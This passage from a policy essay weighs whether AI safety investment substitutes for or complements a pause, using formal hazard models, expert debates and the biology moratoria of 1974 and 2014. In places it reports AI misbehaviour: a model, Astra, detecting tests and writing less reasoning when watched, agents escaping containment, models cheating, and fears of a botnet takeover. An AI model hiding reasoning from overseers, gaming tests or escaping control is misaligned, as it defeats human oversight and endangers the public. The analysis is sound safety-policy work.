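She also thought that alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique made language models better behaved and much more useful. A ban on capability research might therefore stop some of the best safety research, or make researchers wait while a government decided whether each project counted as safety research.

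As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory and argued about philosophy. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. She added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the field at the time, had since admitted that its efforts had failed. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

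The period before 2020 is a fairly weak analogy for a pause, because researchers had no capable models then. A pause at the end of 2026 would leave them with models that, according to Amodei, already write most of the code at major AI companies. Belrose was worried about being stuck with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. Developers have since moved past GPT-4, so a pause at today's frontier would not confine researchers to it.

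Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which a leading developer continues until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stops and uses its lead for safety research on the strongest models available. However, the developer may not know when it is close to that point. Safety researchers would also eventually learn less and less from the same model. Nobody can say whether those diminishing returns would set in after six months or ten years, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

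The argument is much stronger against a pause that also stops safety work. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, complained that opponents of a pause often assumed it would do this. The pause he had in mind would let safety research continue and let developers build particular kinds of system once experts judged them safe.

### Progress might jump when a pause ends

The third worry is compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up while nobody is allowed to train stronger models.

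1. A pause stops large training runs, but manufacturers keep making better chips and AI companies may keep installing them.
2. Researchers continue to find more efficient training methods, often in small experiments that the pause does not cover.
3. When the pause ends, companies apply all of this at once.
4. Capabilities then rise within months by as much as they would otherwise have risen over the whole pause, so developers have less time to find and fix problems at each level.

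The size of the jump would depend on what grows during the pause. Belrose used the price-performance of graphics chips, which had doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause, but only about 15 percent more after a six-month pause. A company's stock of chips can grow much faster, because the company also spends more. In Gan's scenario, the stock doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. This assumes investors keep paying for data centres during the pause, which they might if customers still want to use the existing models.

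Training methods would probably keep improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many past innovations needed less computing power than various possible caps would allow, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it somewhat.

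A jump in capability isn't necessarily a rise in risk, though. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out the effect of a pause during which safety research produces nothing, which is about as unfavourable to a pause as an assumption can be. The developer spends longer with its current model and so faces more of that model's state hazard. When it resumes, it has more computing power and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it faces less state hazard there. The balance is

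change in cumulative hazard = (length of pause × state hazard of the current model) − (state hazard avoided later)

In his scenario, the advance from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The overhang therefore helps in this case, and the chance of catastrophe falls by about 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep around. The figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements.

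The result also depends on how step hazard, the danger of advancing, varies with speed. Gan assumes it is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, so the total danger stays the same. If the monthly danger instead rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed doubles the total. The danger could well rise this steeply if developers no longer had time to notice their mistakes. Belrose believed something similar, since she thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps. Someone who thinks that state hazard dominates has much less reason to fear an overhang.

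A regulator could also reduce the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Belrose replied that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause, and that political pressure would probably cause the pause to end hastily. Her objection is stronger for a ten-year pause than for a six-month one.

### A careful developer would hand over its lead

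If only careful developers stop, less careful ones may end up with the most advanced AI. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than developers less focused on safety. Amodei applies the same reasoning to authoritarian states. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to countries without a pause, whose governments would encourage AI investment in the hope of pulling ahead.

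A rival's distance behind the leader is not the same as the time it needs to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the ideas it picks up from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At first it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, but once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the equation's values to match the six-month and 12-month figures, which come from the AI Futures Project, so the model shows how a six-month lead could take longer than six months to close but provides no evidence that 12 months is right. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up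 in 4.4 months.

In the same model, some rules lower the leader's own risk but raise overall risk for the world. Two examples are a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies may use new models for AI research. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

The usual reply is that everyone should pause together. Anthropic seemed to accept this in June 2026. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, describes the company as arguing that the industry needs a pause but that Anthropic can't pause alone because of less cautious developers. The post questions that conclusion. A summary from Fudan University describes a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that pausing is both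 undesirable and infeasible. If the only obstacle were rivals who refuse to join, he could have called a joint pause desirable but unlikely.

A joint pause is vulnerable to cheating. In Gan's model, both countries gain from stopping together, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed would reach the paused frontier sooner and leave the other less time to respond. Deterring this takes more monitoring over time. In his example, an agreement can hold through month 18.9, or through month 25.5 if both countries also carry out verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

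Safety spending by the leader doesn't remove the danger from a careless rival either. A well-tested American model does little to reduce the danger from an untested one elsewhere, unless the rival adopts the same safety methods or the safer model helps defend against the untested one. Amodei hopes for both. Anyone who rejects a pause because rivals won't cooperate also needs to explain how safety investment will deal with those rivals.

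### Delay is costly and might not end

A pause also postpones whatever good AI would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He finds that, if only people alive now count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

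Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of people die in each year of waiting, and that superintelligence will save everyone still alive if it goes well and kill them all if it doesn't. At a 20 percent risk, going ahead now saves 80 percent of people in expectation. After a year's delay only 99 percent are left to save, so the delay has to bring the risk below about 19.2 percent to save more people. A ten-year delay would have to bring it below about 11.5 percent. But if safety work has already cut the risk to 1 percent, a year's delay wouldn't save more people even if it removed all the remaining risk.

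Bostrom writes in his abstract (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026) that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered. Giving weight to future generations makes waiting look better, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay of a few years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

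The losses from a pause would be much larger if it never ended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some temporary moratoriums have led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty, and Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. However, scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

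Barnett thought AI would probably follow the second pattern. A model might hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies required to prove a model safe might fail for decades. Meanwhile, the growing overhang would make ending the pause look more dangerous each year. He also thought a very long pause would require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance, because training would eventually become cheap enough for almost anyone. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Astral Codex Ten likewise expects an overambitious treaty to fail, or never to be signed, rather than produce a dictatorship.

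In his exchange with Manheim, Barnett said he would rather discuss the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending than how much safety research must come before further progress. This treats safety investment as an alternative to a pause. Manheim agreed that the balance of investment mattered, but thought governments needed a "stop button" in case the investment failed, and that they might be unable to build one later.

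### Which of these arguments show substitution?

One way to sort the arguments against a pause is to ask whether each would be weaker if companies did no safety work. If it would, safety investment reduces the value of a pause.

Without safety investment, the argument that careful building makes a pause unnecessary would fail. This is the clearest case of substitution, but it is only as strong as the evidence that safety work lowers risk far enough. The argument that safety research needs strong models would also fail, because a pause can't hold back research that nobody is doing. This is also a case of substitution, but only if safety researchers have little left to learn from existing models or the rules of the pause stop them from working. If they still have plenty to learn and can keep working, a pause gives them time to learn it, and safety investment and a pause become complements.

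The worry about rivals would also weaken. A leader gives up a lot of safety by falling behind only if it is more careful than its competitors. This applies only when the leader pauses alone, because no one gives up a lead in a joint pause. Gan's result also suggests that safety research can help a joint pause last.

Compute overhang and the benefits lost through delay are drawbacks of a pause whether or not anyone does safety work. They can make a pause a bad idea, but they don't show that safety spending can replace it. They matter when combined with the claim about careful building, because a pause with fixed drawbacks stops being worthwhile once safety work has made the remaining risk small enough.

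Anyone who shares Barnett's worry about an indefinite pause, however, has a reason to want more safety research during one. He expects a pause to drag on because nobody can show that a new system is safe, and better interpretability and testing would let someone show it.

Whether a pause is needed then depends mostly on how well safety work performs. After the 2023 debate, Manheim was convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. The optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that specific systems were safe.

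## Why might safety investment depend on a slower pace?

Several researchers think safety work is less effective when AI develops faster, so a developer in a hurry gets much less safety from the same budget. If they are right, safety investment and a slower pace are complements.

### The dependence argument

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticise the view that a country should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They argue that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because it weakens the safety research that advocates of racing rely on.

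The argument builds on a simple model by Carlsmith. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave, where toxic slime covers parts of the rock and gives off poison gas if anyone touches it. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly. Risk evaluation, which includes testing and forecasting, is a rather weak flashlight. The explorers also need what he calls capability restraint, the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

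The argument then runs as follows:

1. A developer is safe only while its capability frontier stays within its safety range. Safety research extends the range, and other AI research advances the frontier.
2. Racing shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, a stronger model replaces each one in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to learn from it or work with its help.
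3. Competition pulls people and AI systems out of safety research and into building stronger models and fending off rivals.
4. Some safety methods work only up to a certain level of capability. One example is AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing harm even if the model is misaligned. The faster capability grows, the sooner these methods become obsolete.
5. Evaluations help only a developer that can act on the results. A developer that can't afford to stop gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.
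6. Racing developers therefore reach each new level having made less safety progress. Since the danger usually rises with capability, racing makes development less safe.

The third step is a choice, which a company could avoid by fixing its safety budget in advance, but the other steps would still apply to it. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with not racing, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Anyone who uses their argument to call for a slower pace than today's would also have to claim that today's pace is already too fast.

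Time and money interact in Carlsmith's model. Suppose, for example, that a developer's frontier is at level 10 and its safety range reaches level 12. Safety research extends the range by one level a year, while the frontier rises by four.

| | Range grows per year | Frontier grows per year | Time until the frontier leaves the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present budget and pace | 1 | 4 | 8 months |
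| Double safety budget | 2 | 4 | 12 months |
| Half the pace | 1 | 2 | 24 months |
| Both | 2 | 2 | Never |

Doubling the safety budget gains only four months at the present pace, but at half the pace it keeps the frontier inside the range for good, so the larger budget and the slower pace are complements. If safety research already extended the range by two levels a year, however, either change would be enough on its own and the other would add nothing, so they would be substitutes.

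The table assumes that doubling the budget doubles the progress, and that safety research doesn't slow down when capability research does. Carlsmith also points out that real capability has many dimensions and that safety is a matter of degree. A commenter on his essay *AI for AI safety* doubts the idea of a safety range, because safety depends on much more than a system's capability. For example, a model may be harmless in a sealed test but dangerous with internet access. This makes the edge of the safety range hard to locate, but it hardly makes safety work quicker, since developers have more conditions to check.

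### How speed affects tests and research methods

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a practical example of the point about evaluations, from safety tests of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Testers also read Astra's written reasoning, but the model wrote down much less of it when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

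OpenAI had already held Astra back for some weeks, so it could wait, but it did not wait for better tests despite the testers' doubts. Rodriguez attributes this to competition, since each week of delay gives rivals time in which they can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Spending more on the same tests wouldn't have helped much if the model could recognise them. Researchers would have needed to invent new ones, and by the time those were ready there might have been a newer model to test.

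A fast pace can also change what kind of safety research a company chooses. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an approach called Bumpers, which relies on about half a dozen separate checks and on trial and error when a model fails one. According to the post, this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, but it is the best available option if capability keeps advancing as quickly as expected.

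The post also describes a risk of this compromise. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests may end up selecting one that passes without being safe. A company with more time could spend more of its budget on methods that don't depend on repeated attempts. The same money might then reduce risk more, though the slower methods might not work.

### Amodei's question about the extra time

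In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he has become convinced that investing in risk prevention isn't enough. He argues that developers, including the company he heads, must also slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is that the agent incidents of mid-2026 showed misaligned behaviour that would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that estimate is roughly right, a research programme that needs three years won't finish in time, however well a company funds it.

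Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because its supporters could not answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models act as agents and sometimes cheat, so researchers can observe the problem directly. He calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

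According to Mint, Amodei would spend the time gained from a slower pace on operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he attributes incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, which is an operational failure, and that he says researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. A company could probably improve its filtering without slowing down. Understanding the models is a much larger task, and the case for more time rests mainly on work of that kind.

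His answer to the 2023 letter is a little hasty. The letter called for shared safety protocols and better regulation, and developing these didn't require models that could deceive people. His question could also justify putting off a pause forever, since researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help enormously with safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions against it. If the world will tolerate only a limited amount of restraint, restraint in the sweet spot does more for safety than an earlier pause, because AI systems can do much of the safety work. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a period will exist or last long.

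He also doubts that the amount of restraint is limited in this way. An early pause might make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice in coordinating. He is sceptical of plans to race ahead and brake at the last second, because the race builds momentum and nobody can be sure that the developers will brake in time. So a pause in 2023 might have been useful as practice even if Amodei is right about the research.

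### How Amodei proposes to gain time

The September essay proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. It would let embedded evaluators publish their findings without its editorial control. According to Infobae, Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluators could also check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

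Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that passing laws takes time, so he wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Companies would need an antitrust waiver to agree on limits.

The third step is to try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei also suggests a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The newspaper's commentator objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where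 it is answering questions about recipes.

That objection also matters for the argument that safety investment depends on a slower pace. If nobody can verify that other developers have slowed down, a developer that does so can't know whether it has gained time for safety research or only given up its lead.

### Extra time needs safety work

The benefit of a slower pace also depends on safety investment. In the numerical example, if development halts for a year with no safety research, the range stays at level 12. The frontier then leaves the range eight months after development resumes, the same time it would have taken without the halt.

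Supporters of a pause have a reason to care about its rules. Carlsmith warns that the most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, focus on prohibition and can neglect the alignment research that a halt would allow time for. These proposals also tend to leave open how anyone would show that development could safely continue.

Extra time is useful even without a safety budget, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several dangers that alignment research can't remove by itself. A government might start a war to stop a rival from building AGI first. Criminals might obtain a well-aligned system, or competition might lead people to voluntarily hand over more and more power to AI. Dealing with these dangers takes legislation, public debate and diplomacy, which people can't speed up at will. Racing also encourages secrecy, which leaves the public with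 less information for that debate.

An extra year helps here however much AI companies spend on safety, as it does with hospitals repairing their software. The link between a company's safety budget and a pause is much stronger for the danger that developers lose control of their systems, because somebody has to do the technical work.

### A halt until alignment is solved

Some people go further and think no realistic amount of spending would be enough at the present pace. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project believes making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The project doesn't expect researchers to be within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems accelerate the research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than the time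 needed, the project concludes that the slowdown would probably have to be international.

Lifland therefore wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks the main goal should be to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. But if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume development, as slowly as it can without losing the race.

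The project's forecasts also suggest that Amodei's measures would gain less time than he hopes. His November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop later ones. The project estimates that, even if this wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei mentioned in September.

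Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have been even more pessimistic. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, they believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter successors. On this view, a pause doesn't make today's alignment budgets more valuable, because today's researchers would fail anyway. It would be more useful to spend the money on enhancing human intelligence during the pause.

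Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI help with alignment on present evidence. He describes it as the most powerful and most dangerous tool available. But he accepts that automated alignment research might not work, in which case avoiding disaster would require a lot of sustained restraint.

The halt-until-solved position makes safety spending pointless only if MIRI's leaders are right. Suppose the safety range grows by only 0.1 levels a year. At the present pace, doubling the budget would delay the frontier leaving the range by about five days. During a halt, extending the range by two levels would take 20 years on the old budget and 10 on the doubled one. So people who think safety spending is nearly useless today should be among those most eager to increase it during a halt.

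The weak point in this argument is the estimate of how hard alignment is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody knows how much labour would solve the main technical problems, so they argue against relying on a small amount being enough. That seems right, but it supports a short delay more clearly than a delay of many years.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar uncertainty. They think fully automated AI research might require some form of pacing, but that with the right preparation, people might manage the risks while capabilities advance even faster than today. They therefore want the government to prepare now with policies that would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated.

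### Do deadlines and live systems teach more?

One objection is that pressure helps safety work. A launch date forces a team to fix the faults that matter, and real use exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. If so, slowing development would also slow safety research and might achieve little.

Suppose all safety progress in the numerical example came from having stronger models. Halving the pace would then also halve the growth of the range. The frontier would leave the range after 16 months instead of 8, but at the same level of capability, so the slowdown would postpone the danger without reducing it.

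Published safety research seldom seems to require frontier models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* classifies safety results by how much they needed the strongest models. Researchers established 64.4 percent of the results with no model or with models below the frontier. For another 32.9 percent, stronger models materially strengthened the work, but researchers had also established the central finding below the frontier. The remaining 2.7 percent depended on frontier models. That share rises to 7.3 percent among the most cited quarter of papers. The field as a whole isn't becoming more dependent on frontier models.

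These figures count results but don't measure how much each one reduces risk. A single discovery about how the newest agents misbehave might reduce risk more than a hundred theoretical papers. Companies also leave some of their research unpublished. And a model below the frontier today may have been at the frontier two years ago, so some dependence on stronger models may show up only after a delay. Still, the figures make it unlikely that halving the pace of capability growth would halve safety progress.

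A company may still have its own reason to stay at the frontier. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, says this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. But a slowdown that covered every leading company would leave each with the strongest models available.

Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow while people went on using today's chatbots and researchers went on studying them. People would keep finding faults, and developers would have more time to deal with each one. The agent incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Companies learned a lot from running capable agents, then held back some of their work to act on what they had learned.

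Evidence about deadlines is thinner. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year deadline, but this reportedly didn't protect its share of computing power. A product deadline can easily take resources from safety work whose benefits come later. Such a deadline is probably more useful for fixing known faults, such as a security hole that engineers must close before release, than for finding out how to align a system more intelligent than its makers. A pause could keep some of the pressure of a deadline by setting dates for safety results, and Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping would keep more of it.

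### Two halts in biology

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research because of its dangers. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. The halt was voluntary and was meant to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to contain them.

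In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them in later years as the feared accidents didn't happen.

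Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with doing much to keep the research from getting ahead of people's understanding of its risks. The example supports the idea that extra time and safety work complement each other. The biologists used a halt of about seven months to agree on precautions, which then allowed them to resume the research.

Their problem was easier than AI's in several ways. Microbiologists knew a good deal about containing germs, whereas AI agents have broken out of the environments that companies built to contain them. A weakened bacterium also doesn't plan how to survive. The halt covered a few kinds of experiment by a fairly small group of scientists, and no company was yet selling products made with the technique. Homeland Security Newswire notes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals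 rarely do.

The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked privately funded researchers to pause as well.

The government used the funding pause to review the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, drew on a commissioned assessment and concluded in 2016 that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing the most dangerous proposals before funding them.

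In Carlsmith's terms, the three years produced better risk evaluation and a new means of restraint, but little safety progress. The review established who should approve a dangerous experiment and on what grounds, but the experiments themselves remained about as dangerous as before. A pause in AI could easily have the same result if its organisers spent it designing an approval process and nobody funded the research that would help systems pass.

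The government could also stop much of this virology research by withholding its own money, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a similar order would have little effect on the leading companies. A virologist who waits three years can return to much the same experiment, while an AI developer may return to find more powerful chips, better training methods and a rival in the lead.

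## What do formal models say about delay and safety research?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model of how safety researchers turn extra time into protection and applied it in four preprints from November 2026. In the model, delay exposes people to already dangerous systems for longer, but it also lets safety researchers learn more before stronger systems arrive. Which effect is larger, and therefore whether delay helps, depends mostly on how productive the safety research is.

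### The takeoff model

All four preprints cover what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. An index F measures capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

A lab owns computing power K, which grows at a constant rate G. It divides this into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

K(t) = K₀ × exp(Gt), with x + s + i = 1

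Capability then grows at the following rate, where a dot means change per month:

Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the computing power used for capability research, and ε sets how strongly that research speeds up when it gets more computing power. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of capability research that uses a model of capability F. It rises with F, so each advance speeds up the next.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

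Ṡ = σ(F) × y(s)

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

Safety productivity, σ(F), is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual share s₀. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this amount when the share changes. A fraction ψ of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab learns some things by studying the models it has deployed. The rest has diminishing returns if α is below 1.

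The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × exp(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying k(F) by the speed of capability growth, Ḟ, gives a monthly rate. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to S halves them. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

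| Input | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months |
| Shares x, s and i | 50%, 5% and 45% |
| Response of research to computing power, ε | 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the speed |
| Productivity of capability research, φ | Rises tenfold over the period |
| Learning parameters, ψ and α | Both 0.5 |
| Safety productivity, σ | 0.086, so a month removes 8.3% of every later hazard |
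| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75%, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 |

Capability grows slowly at first and then very fast, reaching the halfway point only after 15.1 months. Three quarters of the danger comes in the remaining three months. By the end, the hazard is 1.20 a month, which would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level.

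Like the 18 months and the 75 percent, the figure for safety productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, but less directly. The project judged that the 75 percent would fall to about 40 if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. The baseline therefore assumes that a year's delay helps a lot, so it can't be evidence that delay helps. The model is more useful for working out what else follows from that assumption, and what would make delay stop helping.

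### The value of one more month

Suppose a lab stops advancing for a month, continues its safety research, and then develops AI along the same path as before. Gan derives the effect in three steps:

1. Only the state hazard continues during the wait. Let w be its current level, after the protection from existing knowledge. The month adds about w to cumulative hazard.
2. The month adds an amount m = σ(F) × y(s) to safety knowledge.
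3. This knowledge lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month saves about m × A.

The value of the month, measured in cumulative hazard removed, is therefore

v = mA − w

At the start of the baseline scenario, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Waiting sacrifices very little then because the first model isn't very dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile whenever m is greater than w/A, which is only about 0.0017 here, or 2 percent of the baseline learning rate.

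The break-even rate later rises steeply because w grows and A shrinks. It reaches the baseline rate at month 15.9, after which an extra month adds more danger than it removes. If the lab moves its capability researchers' chips to safety during the wait, it learns 2.16 times as fast, the first month is worth 0.255, and waiting longer reduces net danger until month 16.7. If all the chips, including those normally used for safety research, go to customers instead, the lab learns at half its usual rate, and waiting longer stops reducing net danger at month 14.8.

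For a pause of δ months, the formula becomes

hazard removed = v × (1 − exp(−mδ))/m

A 12-month pause at the start removes only as much hazard as 7.48 months would at the initial rate, because each extra month has less hazard left to remove. It reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.875 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a drop the model was constructed to produce.

A later pause can be better than one at the start. Gan tests an idea like Amodei's, that stronger models teach researchers more. In this test, safety productivity triples over the takeoff period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final model. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the risk only slightly, to 27 percent from 30 percent with an immediate pause. With only one of these two assumptions,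 the best time stays within about two months of the start.

### When delay does harm

If safety research teaches researchers nothing, m is zero and v = −w. A pause then only adds exposure, unless computing power grows during it. A general slowdown has the same problem. Without safety knowledge, cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

with both integrals running from F = 0 to F = 1. The second integral doesn't depend on speed, but the first grows as development slows, because the lab spends longer at each level.

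Gan calculates two examples, both assuming zero productivity and a 75 percent risk at full speed. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power delays the end of the takeoff period by a year and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring labs to use 21-month-old models for their research raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay from this rule comes late in the period, when existing models are most dangerous.

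The exception is the overhang described earlier, which can let an early pause lower risk without any safety research at all.

Productive safety research doesn't by itself make delay worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case with no step hazard and the same state hazard at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then depends only on the date, so a slower lab is no safer in any given month, but it faces the danger for more months because its takeoff period ends later. Delay helps in the baseline because later models are much more dangerous than early ones, and it is therefore valuable to know more about safety before building them.

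In the preprint on allocating computing power, Gan considers a lab that gives 14.8 percent of its computing power to safety and cuts capability research slightly. The slower pace lowers risk at baseline productivity but raises it if productivity falls below 16.3 percent of baseline. This threshold is much higher than the 2 percent for a pause at the start. A lasting cut in research spreads the delay across nearly all levels of capability, including the dangerous ones.

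### Does more safety work make a pause more valuable?

In the formula v = mA − w, safety work can either complement a delay or substitute for it. Extra safety work during the delay raises m, which makes the month of delay more valuable. Knowledge from earlier safety work makes it less valuable. If a lab already knows enough to halve all its hazards, A and w both halve, and so does the value of the month. A lab that spends more on safety before and during the delay gets both effects.

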